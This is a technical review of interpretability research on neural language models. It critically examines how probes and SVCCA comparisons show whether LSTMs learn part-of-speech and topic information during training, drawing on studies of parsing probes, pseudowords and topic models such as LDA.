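These figures come from the paper's final version. The accuracies for the taggers trained on Groningen text differ widely between the first preprint and this version, so any figure quoted from the study needs to be cited with its version.

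Saphra and Lopez also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of uncertainty per tag. For the coarse parts of speech, it is 8.9 (about 3.15 bits) with shuffled labels, 4.3 (about 2.10 bits) for the next tag and 1.2 (about 0.26 bits) for the current tag. A perplexity of 4.3 means the tagger is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tags.

The shuffled labels have the same tag frequencies as the real ones but are unrelated to the text, so 3.15 bits is roughly the uncertainty that remains when we know only how common each tag is. Reading the preceding words removes about one bit of this uncertainty, and reading the word itself removes another 1.8 bits.

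Most of that second reduction does not require grammar. In English, giving each word its most frequent tag is right 86 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the corpus. The current-tag tagger is right 93 percent of the time, so context could have added at most 3 to 7 points.

Next-tag prediction cannot rely on looking up the word, because the tagger has not yet received it. The tagger has to predict from the words so far. Much of this can still depend on only the last word or two. After "the", an adjective or a noun is likely, and a tagger can learn that without representing phrases. But after "The keys to the cabinet", the sentence still lacks its main verb, so "are" or "were" could follow. After "She lost the keys to the cabinet", the sentence already has its main verb and could end. The last five words are the same in both, so a tagger has to retain some information about the start of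 the sentence to predict differently.

Next-tag prediction is therefore the better test of syntax. But Saphra and Lopez do not report what a simple table of tag sequences would score, so we cannot tell from the 50 percent how often their tagger used anything beyond the last word or two.

### When a dictionary beats BERT

In *Pareto Probing*, published a year after Saphra's Edinburgh study, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that labelling the current word is too easy to reveal much about a network. They judged probes by both accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes for each kind of vector form a curve.

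One of their measures of a linear probe's complexity was the nuclear norm of its weight matrix, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

$$
\lVert W\rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)
$$

A small norm limits how strongly the probe can respond to its input. Another measure was how accurately the probe could memorise shuffled labels in its own training text, which also works for feedforward probes. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, the shuffling ignored word types, so "house" could have a different label each time it occurred.

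When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes did best on vectors that encode only the identity of the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, these vectors and fastText's context-free vectors beat BERT's at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task, not to BERT containing less grammatical information than a dictionary. Word lookup alone scored 86 percent in English and Basque, 87 in Finnish, 83 in Turkish and 72 in Marathi.

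The word-identity vectors may succeed partly because the norm covers only the probe's matrix and leaves out the vectors themselves, which Pimentel and colleagues trained along with the probe. That cannot explain fastText's success, because they kept its vectors fixed.

They proposed dependency parsing as a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on (its head). They removed the LSTM from a standard parser so that any contextual information had to come from the vectors. The score was the area under the accuracy-complexity curve, with memorisation as the measure of complexity. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random vectors 0.39. BERT also led clearly in Basque and Finnish and narrowly in Turkish, but in Marathi it was slightly behind fastText (0.25 against 0.27). Parsing therefore separated vectors that had looked alike in tagging, though not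 in every language.

### Ambiguous words and nonsense words

Tags do require context when a word is ambiguous. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The sailor dogs the hatch", where "dogs" is a verb. A lookup would label it a noun. A model that reads from left to right has to tag "dogs" before it reaches "the hatch", and what it has learned about the word favors a noun. Predicting the next word's tag could be easier here, since a verb is a reasonable guess for a tagger that has seen only "The sailor".

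A nonsense word has no dictionary entry, but a reader can still tell from its position that "florp" is a verb in "She wanted to florp the letter". The Edinburgh model would treat "florp" as an "unknown" token, with the same embedding as any other rare word. A probe that labelled it a verb here and a noun in "She opened the florp" would have to be using context. Accuracy on unknown tokens alone would therefore be a useful measure, although the vocabulary filter left few of them in the text.

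Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, ran a larger test of this kind on transformers. They took real English sentences with known dependency trees and replaced words with pseudowords that had the same fine-grained part of speech and suitable endings. The resulting sentences resemble Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", with words such as "the" and "of" left in place and the tree unchanged. The idea goes back to Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957), which is well formed but makes no sense.

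Two kinds of probe were trained on ordinary sentences to predict the distance between words in the syntax tree, then tested on nonsense sentences. The "perceptron" probe reconstructs the whole tree from these distances, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right. On nonsense sentences, its score fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. With BERT, it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

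The score for the "structural" probe was the correlation between predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that such probes rely partly on word meaning. A probe trained on ordinary words may fail on unusual ones, so they did not claim that the networks lack syntax. Pseudowords are also unfamiliar input for the networks themselves, which could lower the scores even if meaning played no role.

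The replacements did not change the part-of-speech sequence, so a parser that used only the correct tags would have scored the same on both sets. The probes must have used something beyond the tags or failed to recover the tags of the pseudowords, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Even a perfect score would have been a limited result, because the probes predict trees without labels or directions. A five-word sentence has only $5^3 = 125$ such trees, compared with just over a billion when every link also has a direction and one of 36 relations.

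### The same tags, different trees

Some sentences have the same part-of-speech tags but different structures. In "She saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" most naturally describes how she saw him. In "She saw the man with the beard", "with the beard" describes the man. A tagger could label every word in both sentences correctly without distinguishing their structures.

The difference appears if we label each word with the phrases above it in the tree. For the final word of each sentence, these labels are:

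| Label | "... with the telescope" | "... with the beard" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun | noun |
| Parent | noun phrase | noun phrase |
| Grandparent | prepositional phrase | prepositional phrase |
| Great-grandparent | verb phrase | noun phrase |

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, trained feedforward probes to predict these four labels from the layers of several LSTM networks. One was a four-layer language model that combined a forward network with a backward one. The table compares the language-model results, in percent, with those of a lookup that assigns each word its most frequent label.

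| Label | Lookup | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

The best layer beats the lookup by 5.6 points on part of speech and by 24.4 on the grandparent label, so context can matter far more for the grandparent label. Blevins and colleagues did not test an untrained LSTM, which might also show some of the 24.4-point gain. An untrained network had done surprisingly well on CCG supertags, which also depend on a word's surroundings.

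Blevins and colleagues concluded that deeper layers capture higher-level syntax, and Saphra and Lopez cited the study as a reason to expect part of speech to come first. The language model fits this conclusion only loosely, because all four labels peak at the second layer. The labels do show a weaker pattern in how quickly they rise: the first layer provides 65 percent of the total improvement over the embeddings for part of speech, 54 percent for the parent, 39 percent for the grandparent and 21 percent for the great-grandparent.

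The strongest evidence against using tags as a measure of syntax comes from another network in the same study, an LSTM trained to parse. It received correct part-of-speech tags as input, and a probe on its input layer recovered them 99.9 percent of the time. By the fourth layer, accuracy had dropped to 89.6 percent, the lowest of the parser's layers and barely above the lookup. Yet that layer gave the best results of any network on grandparents (82.5 percent) and great-grandparents (71.8 percent).

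Blevins and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether two words are directly linked in a dependency tree. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For the language model, probe accuracy rose from 62 percent on the embeddings to 80 percent on the third layer, then fell to 73 percent. The unlinked pairs were words chosen at random from the same sentence. Linked words are usually closer together than random pairs, so a probe could have done part of this task by detecting distance.

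### What tags are good for

Tags are popular largely for practical reasons. An automatic tagger can label any amount of text with almost no effort. Every word has exactly one tag, so every vector has a label, and a researcher can use the same words and labels for each layer and stage of training. The universal tags also allow comparisons between languages. Starace and colleagues used the same 17 for English, Italian and Greek.

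Tags also constrain structure, even if they do not determine it. The Groningen Meaning Bank's *Annotation Manual* notes that wrong part-of-speech tags cause many parsing errors, and that annotators can repair the whole tree in such cases by correcting the tag. For example, the words in "The sailor dogs the hatch" cannot form a complete sentence if "dogs" is a noun.

Starace and colleagues found signs that networks store part-of-speech tags and dependency relations together. They trained probes on RoBERTa and averaged the vectors of all the words that the probe assigned to one category. They then subtracted this average from the vectors of another category and ran the probe again. Subtracting the average for auxiliaries such as "has" reduced accuracy on verbs by 53 percent, while subtracting the average for verbs reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11 percent. Subtracting random vectors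 had little effect. They reported similar interference between parts of speech and related dependency relations, such as subject or object. These results make it more plausible that a network that encodes parts of speech also encodes something about structure, but they come from a transformer and may not carry over to an LSTM.

Part-of-speech tags become a problem when researchers use them to draw conclusions about syntax. Saphra and Lopez conclude that a language model naturally makes its first large gains by encoding both syntax and part of speech. Their tags can support the claim about part of speech, but a claim about syntax in general would need labels that differ between "telescope" and "beard". Great-grandparent labels would differ, and since each word has exactly one, researchers could train a separate tagger on them and compare it with the language model in the same way. They would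 first have to parse the text automatically, and the resulting labels would probably contain more errors than spaCy's tags.

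## Wikipedia article identity as a stand-in for topic

Wikipedia already divides its text into articles, so Saphra and Lopez could label words by topic without an annotator or automatic tagger. They took the 100 longest articles and labelled every token, including punctuation, with the article it came from. This gave them 665,000 tokens for training, 97,000 for development and 191,000 for testing, an average of about 9,500 per article across the three sets.

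The language model's training data includes all of this text, so the model trained on the 191,000 test tokens once in every epoch, although the taggers never did. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that this overlap may make the taggers and the language model look more alike. They argue that the topic tagger and the coarse part-of-speech tagger remain comparable because both used the same text. That is true only if the overlap affects both taggers' similarity to the language model equally. A language model that has partly memorised an article seems more likely to gain information about the article's identity than about parts of speech.

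The topic tagger does far better than its shuffled version but is still wrong almost two-thirds of the time. The last column shows perplexity converted into bits.

| Label to predict | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of the current word | 37 | 16.3 | 4.03 |
| Article of the next word | 36 | 19.1 | 4.26 |
| Shuffled article labels | 5 | 81.5 | 6.35 |

(The first preprint reported 40 percent for the next word.) With shuffled labels, a tagger's best strategy is to always name the longest article, so the 5 percent accuracy suggests that this article contains about one in twenty tokens.

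The topic tagger's accuracy drops by one point when it predicts the label of the next word instead of the current one, while accuracy for coarse parts of speech drops by 43 points. The topic tagger's drop is small because the current and next words have different article labels only at the last token before a change of article. The test text has 99 such places if the articles appear whole, one after another, or one every 20 to 25 tokens if sentences from different articles are mixed together. The one-point drop could come from these changes of article or from training the two taggers separately.

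### What the tagger can learn

An article on railways contains "locomotive" and "platform" more often than most others, and a tagger that learns this has learned something about topic. But it can also learn that one article repeats the names of certain generals, another uses British spelling, and a third is a biography with "he" as the subject of most sentences. Formatting can also help the tagger identify an article, since very long Wikipedia pages are often lists, and a list of election results has its own pattern of numbers and punctuation.

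Preprocessing weakens some of these cues. Lower-casing removes capital letters, and the vocabulary filter drops sentences with very rare words, which removes the most obscure names. But a name that occurs several hundred times stays in, even if most of those occurrences are in one article.

The tagger can benefit from such details because its test text comes from the same articles as its training text. This is unavoidable, since a classifier cannot name an article it never saw in training. Saphra and Lopez used 70 percent of the text for training, 10 percent for development and 20 percent for testing, but do not say whether they split it by sentence or by longer passages. If they assigned single sentences at random, about nine in ten test sentences would be next to a training sentence, which would often mention the same people and places. Longer passages would make the test harder. Either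 way, the score does not measure whether the tagger could recognise the subject of an unfamiliar article.

Two articles might cover different fronts of the same war. "The army retreated across the river" could come from either, so recognising the subject perfectly would not be enough to identify the article. If the 100 articles covered 20 subjects, with five equally long articles on each, a tagger that always identified the subject correctly but had no other information would be right 20 percent of the time. To do better, it would have to learn what distinguishes articles on the same subject, such as names and habits of style.

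The opposite problem arises with an article about a country, which may cover geology, medieval wars and football. Every word in the article has the same label, so the tagger has to give the same answer for all three subjects. A language model predicts words better if it treats them differently, so it could represent topic well and still not resemble the tagger. This may be one reason its recurrent layers were less similar to the topic tagger than to the shuffled one.

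A sentence such as "It was not until then that they did so" could appear in any article, so the tagger can only identify the topic from earlier sentences. But for a word like "locomotive", the word's own embedding may be enough. Separate scores for function words and content words would show how much the tagger relies on earlier context, but Saphra and Lopez report one figure for all words. They also give no score for simply counting the words read so far, which would correspond to the word lookup used in part-of-speech tagging.

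### How topic models define a topic

Researchers who study topics usually define them differently. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of several topics. The model assumes that a document $d$ came about in this way:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions $\theta_d$, for example 60 percent war and 40 percent politics.
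2. For each word, draw a topic from those proportions.
3. Draw the word from that topic's distribution, $\beta_k$.

The probability of a word $w$ at any position in the document is then

$$
P(w\mid d)=\sum_k \theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}
$$

If "army" has a probability of 0.01 under war and 0.001 under politics, its probability in this document is $0.6\times 0.01+0.4\times 0.001=0.0064$. Fitting the model to a collection of texts means inferring from the words the topics and proportions that best explain them, with no topics defined in advance.

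LDA can represent an article about a country as a mixture of geology, war and football. It can also give two articles about the same war nearly identical topic proportions, whereas their article labels are as different from each other as from the label of an article on jazz. Because LDA can assign proportions over the same topics to any new document, researchers can test a classifier on documents outside its training set.

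The model ignores word order, which makes it poor at predicting the next word. It also handles words such as "the" poorly, since they are common in every document but must still be assigned to a topic.

### Local syntax and document-wide topic

Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues dealt with this in *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (2004) by using a second model for syntax. They observed that all words follow short-range syntactic constraints, while only content words also depend on what the rest of the document is about. Their syntactic component is a hidden Markov model, which moves from one word class to the next with fixed probabilities. Most classes have their own list of words, such as prepositions or pronouns. When the model reaches one special class, it draws a topic from the document's topic proportions and then a word from that topic.

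They fitted the combined model, with 200 topics and 20 classes, to about 13 million words of general English and educational texts. With LDA alone, the four most probable entries in one topic were "the", "blood", a comma and "of". The corresponding topic in the combined model began with "blood", "heart", "pressure", "body" and "lungs". The combined model assigned only about 20 percent of the words to its topic component. At that rate, a sequence of 35 words would contain about seven that depend on the topic, yet the Edinburgh tagger has to predict the article at every word.

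Which words count as topical depends on the collection. When Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model to papers from a machine-learning conference, it put "model", "algorithm" and "network" in the syntactic classes because they occur in nearly every paper. Similarly, a word can help to identify one of the 100 Wikipedia articles only if it is unevenly distributed among them.

Griffiths and colleagues also used the topic proportions to sort 500 documents into 15 groups, such as editorials and romance fiction. Guessing according to the group frequencies would be right 9 percent of the time. When trained on those documents, LDA scored 51 percent and the combined models scored between 41 and 45 percent. They suggest that the combined models did worse because their topic component handled so few of the words. Another possibility is that the groups differ in style as well as subject, and that LDA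 picked up the style from function words. A classifier that predicts article identity would also benefit from using style.

Dieng, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *TopicRNN*, built a similar division into a recurrent language model. The recurrent state $h_t$ handles the local sequence, and a separate vector $\theta$ summarises which content words the document contains. The model scores each possible next word $w$ by

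$$
P(x_{t+1}=w)\propto \exp\!\big(v_w^\top h_t + (1-l_{t+1})\,b_w^\top\theta\big)
$$

Here $v_w$ and $b_w$ are learned vectors for the word $w$, and $l_{t+1}$ is 1 if the next word is a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of") and 0 otherwise. The topic vector therefore affects only content words. When the model predicts real text, $l_{t+1}$ is not yet available, so the model estimates the probability of a stop word from $h_t$ and averages over the two cases.

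On newspaper text, adding the topic vector to a network with 10 recurrent units lowered test perplexity from 225.0 to 172.2. With 100 units, perplexity fell from 142.1 to 122.3, a smaller gain in both absolute and relative terms. A larger recurrent network may pick up more of the topic by itself. An ordinary LSTM with two layers of 200 units, the size of the Edinburgh model, scored 115.9, while a 100-unit network with a topic vector and a different gated design reached 112.4.

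These gains show that recurrent networks were missing some useful information about the document, though they may have captured some of it. Researchers still considered the problem open three years later, when *Recurrent Hierarchical Topic-Guided RNN for Language Generation* (2019) described topic models as well suited to capturing long-range dependencies and used them to guide a recurrent network.

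### How far back an LSTM uses content words

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much of the preceding text an ordinary LSTM language model uses. They trained it normally, then shortened, shuffled or replaced parts of the context at test time and recorded how much worse its predictions became. They used newspaper text and Wikipedia articles.

Removing everything more than about 150 tokens back raised perplexity by only 1 percent on the newspaper text. On Wikipedia, that distance was about 250 tokens. Distant context improved predictions of nouns and verbs, while predictions of determiners depended only on about the last 10 tokens.

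Shuffling the words beyond the most recent 50 had no effect, but replacing them with random text did. Like LDA, the model was therefore using which distant words had occurred but not their order. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the model represents the distant past only as a rough semantic field or topic.

They then deleted words by type. In the newspaper text, removing all content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 percent, while removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17 percent. Removing function words raised it by about 15 percent, about the same as random deletion did. More than 20 tokens back, only removing content words had a sizeable effect.

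A further test separated the effect of general subject matter from that of particular words. It measured perplexity on words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting all the distant context raised it by 12 percent. The model evidently relied more on the surrounding vocabulary than on the word's own earlier occurrences. This is closer to using topic in LDA's sense than to recognising an article by its names.

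Deleting words also creates unnatural text, and Khandelwal and colleagues point out that a model trained on such text would probably be affected less. Their network had three layers of 1,150 units, so it could store far more distant information than the Edinburgh model. It trained on sequences of about 70 tokens but used context two or three times that far back. Changing the training length, the dropout or the model size did not alter this pattern. The 35-token limit in the Edinburgh study therefore restricts how the model can learn to keep topic information, but does not necessarily stop it from carrying that information further. The newspaper training set had 0.9 million tokens, not many more than the topic tagger's 665,000.

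### Topic mixtures in later language models

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, probed transformers for LDA's topic proportions instead of article labels. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect that a network trained only to predict words would encode topic information.

The argument concerns exchangeable sequences, whose probability stays the same however we reorder them. De Finetti's theorem says that such a sequence behaves as if each word were an independent draw from a fixed but unknown source $\theta$. It follows that

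$$
P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\int P(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x_{1:n})\,d\theta
$$

The best prediction therefore averages over the possible sources, weighting each by how well it fits the words so far. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about pets or trains. "Cat" has a probability of 0.02 in pet texts and 0.001 in train texts, and these probabilities are reversed for "platform". Before the first word, each word has a probability of 0.0105. If the first word is "cat", the probability that the text is about pets rises to 95 percent. "Cat" now has a probability of about 0.019 as the next word, and "platform" about 0.002. A network that learns to make these predictions has to respond to the words as though it had inferred the topic.

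Real sentences are not exchangeable, though topic depends little on word order. Even for exchangeable text, the theorem constrains only the predictions. It does not require any layer to store the topic in a form that a linear probe can read, so whether a layer does so has to be tested empirically.

Zhang and colleagues first generated 10,000 artificial 100-word documents from five known topics. They trained a small left-to-right transformer on the documents, froze it, and trained a linear probe to predict each document's true topic proportions. In the easiest setting, the probe identified the main topic 82.8 percent of the time, and LDA scored 87 percent. But a table of word vectors, trained together with the probe, scored 85.8 percent without any language model, so individual words were enough for the task.

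To test whether the language model contributed anything, they trained five of these transformers, each on documents from a different set of topics, then probed each model on all five collections. If the models had merely given every word a distinct vector, the probes should have done equally well on all five, but each did well only on the collection its model was trained on. The models had evidently organised words according to the topics in their training text.

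For natural text, they used newsgroup posts and high-quality Wikipedia articles. They fitted LDA to each collection with either 20 or 100 topics, then trained linear probes to predict the topic proportions from the vectors of several language models. The table shows the percentage of documents for which the probe's main topic matched LDA's, both for the smallest GPT-2 and for the same network with random weights.

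| Text and number of topics | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 20 | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | 73.9 | 32.9 |
| Newsgroups, 20 | 61.4 | 27.3 |
| Newsgroups, 100 | 42.3 | 13.8 |

Training makes a large difference in every row, much larger than in most of the part-of-speech comparisons with random LSTMs. The untrained network's score of 58.1 percent is still high. LDA computes topic proportions from word counts alone, and even random vectors, averaged over a document, preserve much of the information about which words it contains, so the probe can learn from its labels how those words relate to topics.

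The 73.9 percent is not comparable with the Edinburgh tagger's 36 percent, although both tasks have 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues gave the probe one vector for a whole document, often an average over all its words, while the Edinburgh tagger predicts a class at every word from the text processed so far. LDA's topics are not a pure measure of subject matter either. Zhang and colleagues named one of the 20 Wikipedia topics "Biography", which is a kind of article rather than a subject. That topic's most characteristic words include "years", "family", "death" and "early".

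Probes on earlier and later layers recovered the topic proportions about equally well, so the results for these transformers don't support the idea that topic is encoded mainly in the higher layers. Zhang and colleagues also probed the newsgroup posts at 100 points between beginning and end. They found that the probes were more accurate where the language model predicted words better, even after controlling for position and the difficulty of the whole document. This could be because topic information helps prediction, but a passage full of typical vocabulary could also make both tasks easier.

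## Evidence that part of speech is learned before topic

Saphra and Lopez tracked the shape of the gradients that update the language model and the model's SVCCA similarity to the separately trained taggers over the 50 epochs of training. They concluded from both that the model learns part of speech early and topic late. Only the similarity scores involve topic labels, though, so the gradients are at best indirect evidence about topic.

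### Gradients for common and rare words

For each word the model has to predict, training computes a gradient at the second recurrent layer. The gradient is a list of 200 numbers, one per unit, and each number gives how much the loss would change if that unit's output changed slightly. In their workshop paper, Saphra and Lopez measured whether a gradient falls mostly on a few units or spreads evenly over many. They called this its concentration:

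$$
c(x)=\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_1}
$$

The L2 norm in the numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the L1 norm in the denominator is the sum of their absolute values. For the vector (1, 0), both norms are 1, so the concentration is 1, the highest possible value. For (1, 1), it is $\sqrt{2}/2\approx 0.71$, the lowest possible value for two entries. The vector (10, 10) also scores 0.71, because scaling a vector doesn't change the ratio. With 200 entries, the lowest possible value is $1/\sqrt{200}\approx 0.07$.

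For each word in the vocabulary, they averaged the gradient concentration over all the places where that word was the one to predict, then correlated these averages with word frequency. Common words tended to have more concentrated gradients than rare ones, and this correlation grew during training.

The trend differed between closed classes, such as pronouns and prepositions, which rarely gain new members, and open classes, such as nouns and verbs, which often do. Among closed-class words, the frequent ones had highly concentrated gradients early in training, and the correlation soon levelled off. Among open-class words, the correlation kept rising throughout training. Saphra and Lopez argued that closed-class words shape the network first because they give clear signals about syntax. Open-class words are often ambiguous, as with "report", which can be a noun or a verb, but they are more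 useful for modelling topic, so their importance would keep growing after the model had learned parts of speech.

Frequency alone could explain the contrast, since closed-class words are also much more frequent on average. To control for this, Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, compared 120 words from each group with a similar average frequency, and concluded that word class still made a difference. The control is imperfect because two samples can have the same average frequency but different spreads, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation.

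They also changed their interpretation of open-class words, which they described as essential for modelling topic in 2018 but for predicting specific words in 2019. The later interpretation is more cautious, and the experiment supports it better. A model that gets better at predicting "locomotive" may have recognised an article about trains, or it may have learned that the word often follows "steam".

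The equation for the gradient gives another reason for caution. If $W_v$ is the softmax layer's weight vector for word $v$, then, leaving out dropout,

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial h^2_t}=\sum_v P(v)\,W_v - W_{x_{t+1}}
$$

This gradient is the average weight vector of the words the model predicts, minus the weight vector of the word that actually comes next. Suppose the average is (1, 1). If the next word's vector is (1, 3), the gradient is (0, −2) and its concentration is 1. If the next word's vector is (3, 3), the gradient is (−2, −2) and its concentration is 0.71. The shape of the gradient therefore depends heavily on the next word's weight vector in the softmax layer. A frequent word is the correct answer more often, which could give its weight vector a distinctive shape whether or not the word gives the network any information about syntax.

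Saphra and Lopez ruled out two simpler explanations. Common words did not have much smaller gradients overall, and the gradients at the softmax scores did not show the same strong correlation with frequency. They suggested three other possible explanations, none of which requires the model to represent topic. A few specialised units might handle common words, a common word such as "better" might serve as a prototype for other comparatives, or common words might depend mainly on the most recent context.

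*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, a recent study of a transformer, reports that closed classes also look more compact, needing fewer sparse-autoencoder features than open classes, and that probes identify them more reliably. The paper attributes this mainly to vocabulary, because a class with few members and word forms is easier to cover. It does not treat the result as direct evidence of degrees of abstraction. Vocabulary could also be the main reason for the Edinburgh gradients.

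### How similarity to the taggers changed

The similarity scores are a more direct test of the order of learning. After every epoch, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with fully trained taggers that predict the next word's label. In the second recurrent layer, the coarse part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model. Its score rose until the first cut in the step size, then fell slightly and levelled off. The scores for semantic tags levelled off later than those for part of speech, and the topic tagger's score was still rising when training ended.

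In their first preprint, Saphra and Lopez distinguished between a score that has converged, which stays close to its maximum, and one that has stabilised, which varies within a narrow range at or below its peak. Part of speech stabilised without converging, so "learned early" means that the score stopped changing much, not that the language model's encoding of part of speech was at its best from then on.

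The figure in the workshop paper makes the contrast look cleaner than it is, because Saphra and Lopez divided each curve by its own maximum. Hypothetical scores show what this does:

| Point in training | Part of speech | Topic | Part of speech, rescaled | Topic, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Late | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

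After rescaling, topic finishes above part of speech in the workshop figure, although its actual score is only about half as high. Rescaling preserves when each curve peaks, which the figure was meant to show, but it hides how similar the networks are. A reader who saw only this figure could easily think that the language model ends up representing topic better than part of speech. The longer paper shows the unscaled curves, and topic is the lowest of all the label sets throughout.

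The timing of the peak is also hard to interpret. The first step-size cut, from 20 to 5, may have changed the layers enough for SVCCA to keep a different set of directions, so the fall in the part-of-speech score could be an effect of the cut itself. Repeating the run with the first cut earlier or later would show whether the peak moves with it. The topic curve had not peaked by epoch 50, so we do not know when topic similarity would have stopped growing.

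### Why topic scored below its shuffled tagger

In both recurrent layers, a tagger trained on real topic labels was less similar to the language model than one trained on shuffled labels. Saphra and Lopez originally interpreted this as the language model actively removing long-range context early in training, perhaps to make short-range grammar easier to learn. They noted that the effect was stronger in the second recurrent layer. In the February 2019 revision, they wrote only that the model did not yet capture enough context to identify the topic. Saphra's thesis contains both interpretations. It reprints the revised paper, then introduces the next chapter by saying that the LSTM seems to remove topic information at first.

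The language model could produce this result without removing any information. A tagger trained on shuffled labels can only memorise words, so most of its directions probably reflect which words it has just read. A real topic tagger also has to keep track of earlier content words, so some of its directions will reflect that longer memory. If the language model shares the word information but not the longer memory, the real tagger will score lower than the one trained on shuffled labels.

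Suppose SVCCA keeps 100 directions in each tagger. In the shuffled tagger, all 100 reflect recent words, while in the real one, 60 reflect recent words and 40 reflect topic. The table gives made-up average correlations with the language model at different times.

| Stage of the language model | Word directions | Topic directions | Real tagger | Shuffled tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
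| Later, if it gains topic information | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Later, if it matches the word directions better | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The real tagger's score rises in both of the later cases, but the language model learns about topic in only one of them. The gap between the two taggers' scores distinguishes the cases, shrinking from 0.12 to 0.04 if the model gains topic information and growing to 0.16 if the match on words improves. Saphra and Lopez do not discuss whether the gap shrank, so their rising topic curve is weaker evidence of topic learning than it first appears. However, a score below the floor does not rule out such learning.

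### Other layers and the current tag

The embeddings showed a different pattern from the second recurrent layer. All the embedding layers were highly similar to one another, and the language model's embeddings became less similar to the taggers' over training. Saphra and Lopez suggested that every task benefits at first from the same easily learned properties of words, and that the language model gradually replaces these with more specialised ones. They compared this with the common practice of starting a network with word embeddings trained on another task.

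The language model's design may also have contributed. The workshop paper describes a model that uses the same weights for its embeddings and its softmax layer. The longer study does not mention this design, but if it used it, training would have pushed each embedding to serve as an output vector as well. A tagger's embeddings do not serve as output vectors, so the two sets of embeddings could be expected to become less similar.

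In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at the start of training and then recovered. Saphra and Lopez linked the fall to the information bottleneck hypothesis of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), which holds that a network stores as much as it can about its input in the first phase of training, then discards whatever does not help with its output in the second. The language model and the taggers read the same words, so they might be similar in the first phase and less similar in the second. This explanation requires that the taggers still resembled networks in the first phase even though they had finished training, perhaps because they had so little training text.

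The hypothesis is also disputed. According to Saphra, Saxe and colleagues (2018) found the second phase only in networks whose activation functions flatten out at both ends. This objection is weaker for LSTMs, because their sigmoid and tanh functions flatten out in this way.

Raghu and colleagues had found that lower layers approached their final state first in a five-layer LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank. In Saphra and Lopez's model, however, the first recurrent layer settled slightly after the second, which they suggested might be due to their much larger training set. We therefore cannot attribute this model's earlier learning of part of speech to lower layers encoding it and settling sooner.

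Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison with taggers that label the current word. The curves had similar shapes, but the ranking changed. The score for the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply in every layer, while the scores for the taggers trained on the Groningen corpus often rose slightly. The tagger for Penn Treebank tags now came closest to the language model. (A remark in the thesis names the coarse tagger instead, which contradicts both the paper and the remark's own claim that finer tags give greater similarity.)

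The coarse tagger's similarity score fell with the switch from next-word to current-word tags, even though its accuracy was far higher, at 93 percent against 50. One possible explanation is that similarity depends partly on whether two networks are predicting something about the same word. A language model's top layer is used to predict the next word, so it may resemble a poor next-tag tagger more than a good current-tag one. That would not explain why the other taggers' scores rose. The ranking is also poor evidence that the model encodes local categories more strongly, since the current word's tag is the most local label and switching to it lowered the coarse tagger's score.

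### What the flat probe curves mean

The probe results differed from those of SVCCA. Probe accuracy changed little between epochs for both the current and the next tag, although the language model's loss fell and its layers kept changing. In the version of the paper reprinted in Saphra's thesis, Saphra and her coauthor argued that the probes must be learning for themselves which vectors go with which tags. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns.

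The argument assumes that if a language model changes a lot, a good measure of part of speech should change too. But the tags could have become decodable early and stayed that way while later training improved the model's predictions in other ways. In that case, even a perfectly sensitive probe would produce a flat curve.

Saphra and Lopez took their first snapshot after one full pass through the training text, or about 162,000 updates, so a rapid rise in accuracy during that first epoch would not appear in their curves. Such a rise would be consistent with their similarity results, which they describe as showing that part of speech is represented almost immediately.

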